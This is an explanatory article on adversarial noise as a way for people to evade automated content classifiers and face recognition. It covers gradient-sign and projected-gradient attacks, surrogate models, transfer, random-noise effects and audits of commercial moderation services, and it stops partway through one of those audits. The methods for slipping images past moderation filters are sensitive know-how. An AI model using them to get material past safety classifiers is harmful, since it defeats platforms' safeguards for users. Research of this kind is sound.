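# Adversarial noise as a defence against automated content classifiers

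## What is a content classifier, and what does it mean to defend against it with noise?

Adversarial noise is a change someone makes to a text, image, sound or record so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Security researchers have mostly studied it as a threat, but people also use it to protect themselves. They alter a portrait so that a face-recognition service cannot link it to a name, hide their real web searches among fake ones, or respell a word so that a platform's filter misses the post.

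A content classifier is a trained model that scores an item for some category, such as "nudity", "hate speech", "this is Anna's face" or "wants to buy running shoes". Some action follows when the score passes a threshold. The operator is whoever runs the classifier, and may be a platform, a state, an advertiser or a camera company. The protector is the person who adds noise so that the classifier fails on their own material. Protective noise is anything they add for that purpose, whether it is calculated against a model, generated at random or made up of decoys.

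### From upload to decision

Suppose someone uploads a photograph to a social network. Software first turns it into a grid of numerical pixel values (a caption would become a sequence of numbered word fragments). The model uses these numbers to compute features, which are intermediate quantities that help to tell one category from another. In older filters, engineers chose the features by hand, such as whether a message contains the word "free". A neural network learns its own features from labelled examples. These need not correspond to anything a person would notice in the picture, so noise that people overlook can still affect them. Finally, the model combines the features into a score, such as 0.93 for "nudity" on a scale from 0 to 1.

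Once the classifier has scored a post, the platform still has to decide what to do with it. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) explains that on Facebook and Instagram, a model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and separate enforcement software then determines whether to delete it, demote it or send it to human reviewers. An operator might automatically delete everything that scores above 0.9 and send reviewers anything between 0.6 and 0.9 (the numbers are invented). According to Meta's *How technology detects violations*, the company removes millions of posts and accounts a day, most of them automatically. Meta ranks the items that go to reviewers so that they see the potentially most harmful ones first, and then trains the model on their decisions.

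If a protector's photograph scores 0.93, the noise only has to push the score below 0.9, not make the model mistake the picture for something else. But if the new score is 0.8, the photograph goes to a human reviewer, who won't be affected by noise too faint for people to notice.

The share of decisions that people make is shrinking. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) sets out a phased move to "AI-first enforcement", in which newer models take over wherever they have consistently beaten the existing systems in tests. People remain responsible for the policies, the training of the models and the most consequential decisions, such as final appeals over disabled accounts. Meta says the new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages, and cope better with slang, code words and emoji. In its early tests on adult sexual solicitation,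 they caught more than twice as much violating content as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. If the company's figures hold up, coded spelling would be less useful to a protector, but noise that works on models and not on people would encounter fewer human reviewers.

### Two ways to be wrong

A false positive is an item that the classifier flags but that does not belong to the category. A false negative is an item in the category that the classifier misses. Precision and recall measure how common these errors are. Precision is the share of flagged items that belong to the category, and recall is the share of items in the category that the classifier flags. If 80 of a day's posts break a rule and the classifier flags 50 posts, 40 of them correctly, precision is 40/50, or 80%, and recall is 40/80, or 50%.

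Raising the threshold usually improves precision but lowers recall, because the classifier flags fewer posts and the least certain ones drop out first. Meta chose this trade-off in January 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg announced that the company's filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). A higher threshold also lets a smaller disturbance push an item below it.

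No threshold prevents both errors. Meta gives the example of a misleading health headline, a screenshot of the same headline with a computer's menu bar, and a near-identical picture in which two changed words make the headline true. Software that treats all three alike removes the true headline, while software that is strict about differences lets the misleading screenshot through.

Protective noise can cause false negatives or false positives. Altering an item so that the classifier misses it lowers recall, while planting decoys that the classifier wrongly flags lowers precision (how far depends partly on how rare the category is). Noise can also correct an error. If a face recogniser fails to identify Anna in an altered portrait, the result is a false negative, because the portrait does show her. But if noise stops a nudity filter from deleting a photograph of a marble statue, it has corrected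 a false positive, and the result is correct under the operator's own rules.

### When noise acts, and what form it takes

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) separates the training stage, in which a model learns from examples, from the deployment stage, in which the finished model makes predictions about new items. Poisoning means inserting or modifying some of the training data, whereas evasion means modifying an item that the deployed model is about to classify, without changing the model. Evasion therefore protects only the items that carry the noise. Poisoning can also make a model less accurate on other people's items, but only if the operator collects the poisoned material and trains on it, so the effect comes later.

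Smart (2021), in *Addressing Privacy Threats from Machine Learning*, applies the same division to people who resist surveillance. Her example of noise used when a model classifies an image is a pair of glasses that researchers designed in 2016 to fool face recognition. Her example of noise in training data is TensorClog, which alters images so that models trained on them become less accurate. She also classes a line of clothing as poisoning because it triggers automated licence-plate readers and feeds them junk data. That seems right only if the operator later trains a model on those records. Otherwise the junk clutters the database but doesn't affect the model.

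Operators do retrain, however, and Smart notes that they may periodically replace a deployed model with one trained on the latest data. An altered post that evades the classifier in March can be a training example by June. If a reviewer has labelled it correctly by then, the next model learns to recognise that kind of noise. A wrong label poisons the training data, whether or not the protector intended that.

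The noise can take three forms. The protector can change the item itself, as with the altered portrait, or leave it alone and surround it with decoys, which are false items that resemble it. TrackMeNot, a browser extension, creates decoys for web searches by sending invented queries in the user's name. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How to Obfuscate*, Helen Nissenbaum, Daniel Howe and Vincent Toubiana developed it in 2006 in response to the US Department of Justice's request for Google's search logs. In an example from Nautilus' *How to Obfuscate*, someone who looked for a café with wifi in Chelsea also appears to have looked for kennels in Savannah and fresh juice in Miami. The third form is a flood of junk meant to do damage through its volume. Each decoy has to be plausible or the operator will filter it out, but the items in a flood can be individually worthless as long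 as the operator has to process them.

All of these can affect a model either after it is trained or during training. Fake searches mislead a finished profiling model about one user, and they become poisoned training data when the advertiser trains its next model on the logs.

### What the protector knows about the model

White-box access means having detailed knowledge of the model. NIST's definition covers the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters (the settings that govern training). In practice, the model's learned parameters matter most, because they make it possible to calculate exactly how each small change to an item affects its score. Someone with black-box access knows little or nothing about these details, and may or may not be able to submit items and see the model's outputs. Grey-box access covers the cases in between, such as knowing the architecture but not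 the parameters.

Protectors nearly always have black-box access, and even that is often limited. A user can post a picture and see whether it stays up, but each failed attempt may count against the account. Someone walking past a camera gets no feedback. Protectors therefore usually compute the noise on a surrogate model, which they can inspect, and hope that it transfers, meaning that noise that misleads the surrogate also misleads the operator's model.

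Engineers test a classifier's security against white-box attackers, because a model that withstands someone with full knowledge of it should withstand anyone weaker. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of protective changes to images, that the black-box test is the demanding one for a protector. A white-box success shows that the noise works against a model the protector can inspect, which is seldom the model that will process their photograph.

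### The reversal of roles

NIST's taxonomy calls the person who disturbs a model the attacker, and the operator's precautions mitigations. These terms suit a spam filter, but they fit poorly when a private individual is protecting holiday photographs from a company that collects faces without asking. Zhang and colleagues therefore call the owner of the image the protector and whoever runs the unwanted system the adversary. "Operator" is a safer word than "adversary", since the same kind of classifier may be used to detect scams. The mathematics is the same whoever uses it, and calling someone a protector does not show that they are in the right.

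The order of moves does change. A spammer whose message bounces can rewrite it and try again, but someone who has published an altered photograph is committed to that alteration, as Zhang and colleagues stress. The operator then has the file and can try as many ways of processing it as they like.

The survey puts what the protector needs into two conditions. Write *x* for the original item and *x′* for the version that the protector releases. The first condition is

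d(*x*, *x′*) ≤ ε

where d measures how different the two versions are and ε is the largest difference the protector will accept. It keeps the item useful to people: friends should still see a normal portrait. The second condition is

F(g(*x′*)) ≠ *y*

where F is the unwanted system, *y* is the output its operator is after (Anna's name, say), and g is anything the operator does to the file beforehand, from routine compression to a deliberate attempt to scrub the noise out. For a moderation classifier with a score *s* and a threshold *t*, this amounts to *s*(g(*x′*)) < *t*.

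The conditions are hard to meet together, because a small ε leaves little room for noise strong enough to survive g. A study's results also depend on which g it tests. Noise that survives compression may not work against an operator who knows the method, and Zhang and colleagues find that most tests involve an operator who reacts weakly or not at all.

### Obfuscation, and what counts as success

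The two conditions apply to changed items, not to decoys, where the real item is sent unaltered and the operator may well have it on file. The standard account of the decoy approach is *Obfuscation* (2015), a book by Finn Brunton, a historian of spam, and Helen Nissenbaum, one of TrackMeNot's developers. According to Herbert Burkert's review for Jotwell, they define obfuscation as deliberately adding "ambiguous, confusing, or misleading information" in order to disrupt surveillance and the gathering of data. People who use it assume that the observer can detect the real signal, so they add similar signals until the real one is hard to single out.

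In *The Fantasy of Opting Out*, Brunton and Nissenbaum make modest claims for obfuscation. They compare it to an orb-weaving spider filling its web with rough copies of itself, which give it a second or two to escape when a wasp strikes. The uses they list are similarly limited: strengthening a privacy system that is already good, covering one particular action, making things marginally harder for an observer, or simply registering a refusal. They recommend it to people who cannot realistically opt out. *Privacy's Trust Gap*, a review in the *Yale Law Journal*, objects that privacy of this kind is second-best at most, and that rules and design that make data processing safe would be better. Brunton and Nissenbaum are unlikely to disagree, since they too present obfuscation as one part of a larger answer. The objection is strongest where such rules are achievable.

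Because these aims vary, so does what counts as success. Sometimes the protector succeeds when the classifier misses one item. NIST would class this as an integrity violation, because the system runs normally but gives a wrong answer. Researchers measure this kind of success by the attack success rate, the share of inputs that the classifier judges differently after they are altered. That rate is of little use for judging TrackMeNot, which lets every real search through. TrackMeNot succeeds if it blurs the user's profile, so that the advertiser's guesses about the user get worse, or so that nobody can say with confidence that a given query came from a person.

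A protector may also aim to make the whole system too expensive to run. NIST's closest term for this is an availability breakdown, in which other users can no longer get timely and reliable service. *Vernacular Resistance to Data Collection and Analysis*, an earlier paper by Brunton and Nissenbaum, counts adding to the time or cost of separating bad data from good as a purpose of obfuscation in its own right, even without a breakdown. Zhang and colleagues take a similar view of image protection. They want the field to stop promising absolute prevention and to judge a protection by the cost it imposes, the authorisation it can grant or withhold, and the evidence it leaves.

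How long the protection has to last depends on what it protects. A few seconds are enough for the spider, and a few days may be enough for someone organising a demonstration. A portrait can stay online for years while the subject's face changes little, and the operator can run each new model on the same file.

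## How is a small change that misleads a classifier computed?

A classifier computes its score from thousands of numbers, such as the brightness values of the pixels in a photograph. Changing one pixel slightly has almost no effect on the score, but slight changes to all of them can add up to a large effect if each change lowers the score. The calculation therefore works out whether each pixel should be made brighter or darker to lower the score.

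### A linear classifier in numbers

The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose its inputs are the pixels of a 100 × 100 greyscale picture, each with a value between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. To lower the sum, the protector darkens each pixel with a positive weight by 0.02 and brightens each pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each pixel then contributes 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 less, and the 10,000 reductions add up to 2. No single pixel changes visibly, since 0.02 is only about five steps on the 256-step brightness scale of an ordinary image file.

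Many classifiers turn the sum *z* into a score between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). The photograph that scored 0.93 for nudity in the previous section would have a sum of about 2.59. Subtracting 2 leaves 0.59, which corresponds to a score of 0.64. Under that section's invented thresholds, this score is low enough to avoid automatic deletion but not human review, which starts at 0.6. Moving each pixel by 0.022 instead of 0.02 would avoid both. If the protector chose each pixel's direction at random, most of the changes would cancel out.

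*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a general formula for this effect. If each of *n* inputs moves by ε and the weights have an average size of *m*, the sum changes by ε*mn*. The effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even if each input moves by the same amount. With 100 pixels instead of 10,000, the sum in the example would fall by only 0.02.

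They also tried it on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they changed every pixel's value by 0.25. A change that large is easy to see, but people can still read the digits.

### The gradient sign method

In a neural network, the effect of one pixel depends on the others, so no pixel has a fixed weight. But a gradient can be calculated for any particular photograph. It lists, for each pixel, how much the output would change if that pixel alone became very slightly brighter. These values act as weights for small changes to that photograph, and they differ for another one.

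Calculating the gradient takes little computing power. Developers train networks with an algorithm called backpropagation, which works backwards through the network to find how each parameter affects the error. They then adjust the parameters. A protector can use the same algorithm to find how each pixel affects the error, and then adjust the picture instead of the parameters.

Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method does this in a single step:

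*x′* = *x* + ε · sign(∇*L*)

Here *x* is the original picture, and the loss *L* measures how far the network's output is from the correct label. ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the gradient's direction for each pixel, +1 or −1, and ε sets the size of the change. Raising the loss on a picture with the label "nudity" lowers its nudity score. To get a particular wrong answer, such as another person's name, the protector uses the loss for that answer and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Any value outside the valid brightness range is then set to the nearest valid one.

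For a linear classifier, no other change of the same size per pixel moves the score further towards a wrong answer. For a neural network the method is an approximation, though often a good one. In the best-known demonstration, Goodfellow and colleagues changed a photograph of a panda by about the smallest amount an 8-bit image file can record, and a network called GoogLeNet classified it as a gibbon. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, another network misclassified 87% of the altered pictures and assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%. These scores were far beyond the threshold, so an operator could not have caught the pictures by looking for low-confidence predictions.

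Christian Szegedy and others had already found such perturbations with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation procedure. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) calls that search time-consuming and impractical. The gradient sign method needs only one gradient per picture.

### Projected gradient descent

A single step uses the gradient at the original photograph, which becomes less accurate as a guide as the photograph changes. This may be why larger steps raise the error rate so little. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) gives error rates of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, when ε, the permitted change, ranges from 2 to 32 brightness levels.

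Projected gradient descent, which Aleksander Madry and others proposed in 2017, takes several smaller steps and computes a new gradient before each one:

1. Shift every pixel by a random amount within the permitted range.
2. Compute the gradient for the current version of the picture.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel has left its permitted range, set it to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
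5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

Each step computes *x*ₖ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₖ + α · sign(∇*L*(*x*ₖ))), where Π is the projection. Because the starting point is random, the calculation doesn't depend on the gradient at one particular point.

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, allowed each pixel to move by up to 9 levels on the 0–255 brightness scale and took four steps of 4 levels each. A pixel that starts at 100 must therefore end up between 91 and 109. Suppose the random start puts it at 103. If the gradient is positive twice, the pixel goes to 107 and then to 111, which the projection cuts back to 109. By then the other pixels have changed too, and brightening this one may no longer help mislead the classifier. If the gradient's sign has flipped, the next step lowers the pixel to 105, a correction that a one-step method can't make.

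Serrano and colleagues compared the two methods on five deepfake detectors, which are classifiers that distinguish real faces from synthetic or altered ones. With full access to the detector and the same limit on how much each pixel could change, projected gradient descent succeeded in 99.6% of cases and the gradient sign method in 71.7%.

### Measuring the size of a change

As in the previous section, the difference between the two versions of an item, d(*x*, *x′*), must be at most ε. Researchers usually define d in one of two ways. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single input value, so an L∞ limit of 0.02 allows every pixel to change by up to 0.02. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an L2 limit restricts the total change rather than the largest one.

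In the linear example, moving 10,000 pixels by 0.02 gives an L∞ distance of 0.02 and an L2 distance of √(10,000 × 0.02²) = 2. Changing 100 pixels by 0.2 each gives the same L2 distance but lowers the sum by only 0.2, because when the weights are all the same size, spreading the change over more pixels has a larger effect. In a real network, some pixels matter much more than others. The best step under an L2 limit is therefore proportional to the gradient, so that influential pixels change most, while the best step under an L∞ limit changes every pixel by the same amount. *Adversarial Examples* notes that using the raw gradient can produce larger local differences, which people may notice as blotches.

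Neither distance measures how visible a change is to people. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel changes many brightness values sharply, so both distances are large, yet hardly anyone would notice. Faint noise across a clear sky may be more visible than stronger noise in foliage. A budget is a convenient limit for the calculation, but a protector still has to look at the result to judge whether the noise is noticeable. Success rates from different studies are comparable only if the studies used the same distance and scale.

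### Why does the weakness exist?

According to Goodfellow and colleagues, researchers first guessed that small changes could mislead neural networks because the networks were extremely nonlinear and developers had not done enough to smooth them out. On that view, misclassified pictures would sit in tiny pockets scattered among the correctly classified ones.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are too linear. Developers build them from components that respond in nearly straight lines because this makes the networks easier to train. Many small changes then add up much as they do in the linear example. When the researchers moved a picture further in the gradient sign direction, the outputs changed along nearly straight segments and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range. They also tested a radial basis function network, a type that responds strongly only near particular points.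 It still misclassified 55.4% of altered digits, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%. But such networks generalise poorly, so they were not a practical replacement.

The strict version of this explanation, in which the network is linear between a picture and its altered version, does not hold. Many networks divide the space of possible pictures into regions, and the output is exactly linear within each region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a picture and its altered version lie in different regions, and that there is more nonlinearity in the gradient sign direction than in a random one. A weaker version is still plausible, since the output can rise steadily across many short linear pieces. The success of the one-step method suggests that it often does.

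High dimension also helps explain this vulnerability, as the linear example shows, but it can't be the whole explanation. In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly all the points of a simple shape such as a sphere lie close to any boundary that cuts it into two sizeable parts. If photographs were distributed like that, almost every one would have a misclassified neighbour, whatever the classifier. But vulnerability also depends on training. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026), a network trained on perturbed pictures classified 61.6% of them correctly at an L∞ budget of 8/255. A network with ordinary training is far more vulnerable on pictures of the same size.

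Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause of adversarial examples in the data. Training rewards a classifier for using anything that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. They define a feature as a function *f* that assigns a number to each picture *x*, such as how furry it looks. With two classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero, which means it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if this average stays above zero even after the most damaging permitted perturbation to every picture. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. It helps on ordinary photographs, but a small change can make it point to the wrong class.

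Their main experiment tested whether perturbations contain such features. They took each training picture, for example one of a dog, chose another class at random, such as "cat", and perturbed the picture until an ordinary network classified it as a cat. Then they labelled it "cat". To a person, nearly all the labels in the resulting training set would have looked wrong. Yet a new network trained on these pictures reached good accuracy on normal photographs with correct labels. Only the perturbations connected the training pictures with their labels, so they must have contained patterns that also occur in photographs of real cats.

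In a harder version, each class had its own fixed replacement label, so all dogs might be labelled as cats. Training on the visible shapes then pushed the network towards wrong answers on normal photographs, but it still classified them more accurately than guessing would. Crawford and colleagues repeated both versions with similar results.

Ilyas and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They used a network with some resistance to perturbations to construct training pictures that contained mainly the features it relied on, and ordinary training on these pictures produced a fairly resistant classifier. This result looks weaker now, because when Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, the new network got only 2.0% of the pictures right at a budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for a network trained directly on perturbed pictures. They conclude that the supposedly robust pictures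 still contained non-robust features.

Another objection, raised in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), is that these features may not be useful in general. If they were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose image representations from them alone. People may also perceive these features to some extent. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people guessed the computer's label for most of the adversarial images at rates well above chance.

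Crawford and colleagues themselves raise the objection that matters most to a protector, which is that some perturbations exploit predictive features but others exploit accidents of one network's parameters, which they call adversarial bugs. To tell these apart, they trained four more copies of each network from different random starting points. A perturbation that also changed the copies' outputs probably altered a feature of the data, and one that affected only the original network was probably a bug. With small budgets, a sizeable share of the successful perturbations were bugs, while with larger budgets most used features.

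Bugs are also fragile. Crawford and colleagues computed perturbations that would not affect the copies, then applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes that they had used in training. About 86% of the pictures returned to their correct label, whereas 95% of those with ordinary perturbations kept the wrong one. The faintest noise is therefore the most likely to work only on the network it was computed on, and some of it may stop working after routine image processing.

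The explanation based on features fits the relabelling experiment best, but it doesn't exclude the others. Ilyas and colleagues say that perturbations can also have other causes. Near-linearity helps to explain why finding the perturbations takes little computation, and the number of inputs helps to explain why each change can be so small.

### Computing noise without seeing the model

The methods described so far require the gradient, and therefore white-box access. Without that access, protectors either estimate the gradient from the outputs of the operator's classifier or compute the noise on a surrogate model.

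The protector can easily estimate the gradient if the operator reveals a score. The protector submits the picture with one pixel slightly brighter, submits it again with the same pixel slightly darker, and divides the difference between the scores by the difference in brightness. This gives an estimate of one entry of the gradient. Estimating the whole gradient for a picture with 10,000 pixels takes 20,000 submissions, so four steps of projected gradient descent would take 80,000. Methods that need fewer submissions change many pixels at once. The Square attack, for example, makes random changes and uses the returned scores to select among them, without estimating a gradient.

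If the operator reveals only a decision, such as whether the post stays up, the protector can start with a heavily altered picture that passes and gradually change it back towards the original, checking at each step that it still passes. This also takes many attempts, and Serrano and colleagues consider querying a classifier that many times to be often infeasible.

With a surrogate, the protector can do most of the work on their own computer. Nicolas Papernot and others showed in 2017 how to build one using only the labels a remote classifier returns. They submitted a small set of inputs to the remote classifier and trained a surrogate network on the resulting labels. They then used the surrogate to generate new inputs that would reveal more about the remote classifier's decision boundaries, obtained labels for those and retrained. They computed perturbations on the surrogate and submitted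 the perturbed inputs to the remote classifier. The commercial classifiers they tested misclassified most of these inputs, although the researchers had no access to the models' parameters or training data. The method still requires a service that returns labels for submitted inputs.

A protector who cannot get any answers from the target classifier has to choose a public model or train one on whatever data is available. According to Zhang and colleagues, the claim then depends entirely on transfer, meaning that a change that misleads this model also misleads the target.

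### How well does noise transfer?

Ilyas and colleagues explained transfer by the predictive features that networks share. If two networks have learned the same features, a perturbation that alters those features should mislead both. Goodfellow and colleagues explained transfer by the similar weights that different models learn for the same task. As evidence, they compared a deep network with a simple linear classifier on altered digits. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

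Both explanations predict that noise will transfer well between similar models, and Goodfellow and colleagues found that it did. They trained twelve networks of the same design that differed only in their random settings, and averaged their predictions. Noise computed on all twelve networks gave the averaged predictions an error rate of 91.1%, compared with 87.9% for noise computed on only one.

But an operator's model is unlikely to be a near-copy of the protector's. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) faced this problem when they tried to test the classifiers of large technology companies and didn't know what data to train a surrogate on. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, they measured how much each kind of mismatch matters. The three tasks were distinguishing bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task, they collected 10,000 pictures through Bing and another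 10,000 through Google. They trained three types of network (AlexNet, ResNet and VGG) on each set, with one class making up 50%, 40%, 30% or 20% of the examples, which gave 24 models per task. Each model served in turn as the surrogate for all the others, and they tested only pictures that a model had classified correctly before the change.

The type of network mattered most. When the surrogate and the target had different architectures, the researchers called the computed perturbations "almost unsuccessful", even though their limits on visible change were loose. They allowed changes of up to 0.3 per pixel and accepted an average structural similarity of 0.4, on a scale where identical pictures score 1. Simple alterations that involve no model, such as blurring the picture or covering part of it with a black square, beat the computed ones in 24% to 30% of the comparisons, mostly where the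 architectures differed.

A different source of pictures did less harm. The Bing and Google models differed clearly on the men-and-women task, but their results almost overlapped for cats and dogs. Class balance had a larger effect, which depended on the direction of the change. When the smaller class made up 20% of the target's training examples, it was easy to get its members classified as the larger class, whatever the balance of the surrogate's data, but extremely difficult to get members of the larger class classified as the smaller. Forbidden posts are usually rarer than permitted ones, so this could help a protector avoid a flag, unless the operator has balanced the training set. It would make it harder to plant decoys that the classifier wrongly flags.

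Noise also transferred better to less accurate classifiers. It transferred well to the classifiers for men and women but poorly to the bicycle classifiers, which were almost perfect. Many content categories are at least as hard to tell apart as men and women. However, the tests used two-way classifications and fairly old networks, and Alecci and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks were far from real conditions.

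The method that transferred best in their tests was a translation-invariant version of the gradient sign method, which looks for noise that would also work if the picture were slightly shifted. *DUMB and DUMBer* (Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up with over 130,000 evaluations, again found it the most effective on average. Two methods that were not designed for transfer had success rates below 5% in about a quarter of their evaluations. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) lists further ways to improve transfer: accumulating gradients over several steps, randomly transforming the picture during the calculation, and computing the noise on several models at once. All of these make the noise depend less on the details of one surrogate.

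Serrano and colleagues applied Alecci and colleagues' scheme to deepfake detectors and got much higher success rates. The rate for projected gradient descent fell only from 99.6% to 89.8% when the surrogate had a different architecture from the target, possibly because the five detectors had the same training data and relied on similar traces of forgery, which made them more alike than their designs suggest. On pictures from a second collection, the rate was 65.1% with the same architecture and 66.7% with a different one. The surrogates had the same training data as the targets, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the method would work for a protector who has to collect other data. The figures also seem to include every altered picture that a detector got wrong, even those it would have got wrong without the noise. The detectors were noticeably less accurate on the second collection,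 so the noise did not cause all of the errors there.

The two sets of results suggest that a protector can count on good transfer only when the surrogate closely resembles the operator's model. A high success rate against one surrogate is therefore weak evidence that the noise will work against an unknown service.

Less evidence is available for large multimodal models, which process pictures and text together and are beginning to take over moderation and image search. Zhang and colleagues list 13 privacy filters that add faint pixel noise, only three of which target such models. They classify VIP (2025) as white-box, and ReasonBreak and GeoShield (both 2026) as black-box. These labels describe the access each method assumes, not how often the noise works.

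The outcome may depend on how the operator built the model. Some developers take a publicly available image encoder, the part of the network that turns pixels into features, and connect it to a language model. A protector who computes noise on the same encoder has grey-box access, with an exact copy of the component that processes the picture first. If the operator trained its own encoder, the protector must rely on transfer between different architectures, where Alecci and colleagues found the largest losses.

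## How much does plain random noise achieve?

Random noise requires no surrogate model, gradient or queries, and anyone can add it with ordinary image software. But it is a very inefficient way to change a classifier's score. In the linear example from the previous section, changing each of 10,000 pixels by 0.02 in the direction that lowered the sum reduced the sum by 2.

Suppose the protector instead tosses a coin for each pixel to decide whether to brighten or darken it. Each pixel still changes the sum by 0.0002, but about half of the changes raise it and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. After *n* random steps of equal size, the total is typically about √*n* steps from where it started, so the typical shift is 0.0002 × √10,000 = 0.02. This is a hundredth of the computed shift and is as likely to raise the score as to lower it, so a photograph that scored 0.93 for nudity would still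 score 0.93.

Noise that is only slightly better than random lowers the score much more. If 60% of the pixels move in the right direction, 6,000 changes lower the sum and 4,000 raise it, for a net fall of 0.4. The score drops to just under 0.9, the example's invented threshold for automatic deletion. Noise computed on a mediocre surrogate can therefore be far more effective than random noise of the same size.

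### The √d factor

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) showed that this ratio applies beyond the example. Let *r* be the L2 size of the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer, and let *d* be the number of input values. If the picture is moved in a random direction until the answer changes, the distance is very likely to be of the order of √*d* × *r*. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly at right angles to the shortest path to the boundary where the answer changes, so only about 1/√*d* of the movement brings the picture closer to that boundary. For the ImageNet photographs in the paper's experiments, √*d* was about 400.

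For a linear classifier, this boundary is flat and the result always holds. For a neural network, Fawzi and colleagues had to assume that the boundary is nearly flat near the picture. If it curved sharply around the picture, much weaker random noise might cross it. They measured flatness by the largest ball that fits on one side of the boundary while touching it, since a flatter boundary leaves room for a larger ball.

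The researchers tested the theory on real networks with noise that was partly random and partly computed. They drew *m* random directions and calculated the smallest successful perturbation that combined only those directions. The theory predicts a size of √(*d*/*m*) × *r*, where *d* is the total number of dimensions and *r* is the size of the smallest unrestricted perturbation. A perturbation restricted to 1% of the dimensions should therefore need to be only ten times as large as an unrestricted one. Across four networks, with 1,000 pictures each, the average sizes were within 10% of the prediction. In one example, random noise and computed noise each made a network classify a cauliflower as an artichoke, but only the random noise is plainly visible in the picture.

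*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) later extended the analysis to other kinds of random noise, including sparse noise, which changes only some of the pixels.

### What errors in random noise reveal

The same geometry also works in reverse. If a classifier sometimes fails in random noise, there must be an error much closer to the original picture. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, calculated how close. For a linear classifier the distance is

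*r* = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each input value and μ is the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which is about −2.33 for a share of 1%. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. A small colour picture from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 input values, so a typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54 away from the original. The classifier gets 99% of these copies right, yet a computed change more than 20 times smaller can mislead it.

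Ford and colleagues tested this formula on several neural networks, using projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. For most pictures, the distance they found was close to the linear prediction. When they added random noise to a photograph of a panda, for example, a network classified 0.1% of the copies as a miniature poodle. According to the formula, the nearest such error should have been at a distance of 0.246, and their search found one at 0.189.

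The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a bound that doesn't require the classifier to be even approximately linear. If the error rate μ in noise of standard deviation σ is below 50%, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary is the operator's best case, because any other shape brings the errors at least as close. The theorem covers only pictures that already contain noise, so the evidence for clean originals comes from experiments.

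An operator therefore can't treat errors caused by random noise and errors caused by computed perturbations as separate weaknesses. As long as random noise causes a classifier to make mistakes, much smaller computed perturbations that fool it will also exist. A protector who sees random noise working can infer that a smaller perturbation exists, but this doesn't tell them how to find it without access to the model.

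### Tests on commercial services

Despite the factor of 400 against it, random noise has misled commercial services in several tests. In April 2017, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran added random black and white speckle to 100 ImageNet photographs and submitted them to Google's image-recognition service (*Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, 2017). They increased the speckle until the service returned completely different labels, which eventually happened for every photograph. The service labelled a teapot "Biology" and an aeroplane "Bird", although both objects were still easy to recognise. It also failed to find faces in speckled portraits and could not read text that people could still read.

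In *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*, Goodman and Wei (2019) reported that simple changes, including random noise and rotation, had success rates of about 100% against services from Google, Microsoft and Clarifai, and about 50% against Amazon's.

The most recent test is also the most relevant to content classifiers. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, published in July 2026, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues audited three services that other companies can use to moderate images: OpenAI's omni-moderation, Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud SafeSearch. They sent about 600,000 queries and tried seven generic changes to the images, none of which used information about the classifiers. Only two of the changes were random noise. One was speckle and the other was Gaussian noise, which shifts each pixel by a random amount. The other five changes were two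 kinds of blur, conversion to greyscale, inverted colours and swapped colour channels.

To compare the services, they took 1,000 pornographic images from one research collection. They defined the attack success rate as

(images flagged before the change but not after it) / (images flagged before the change)

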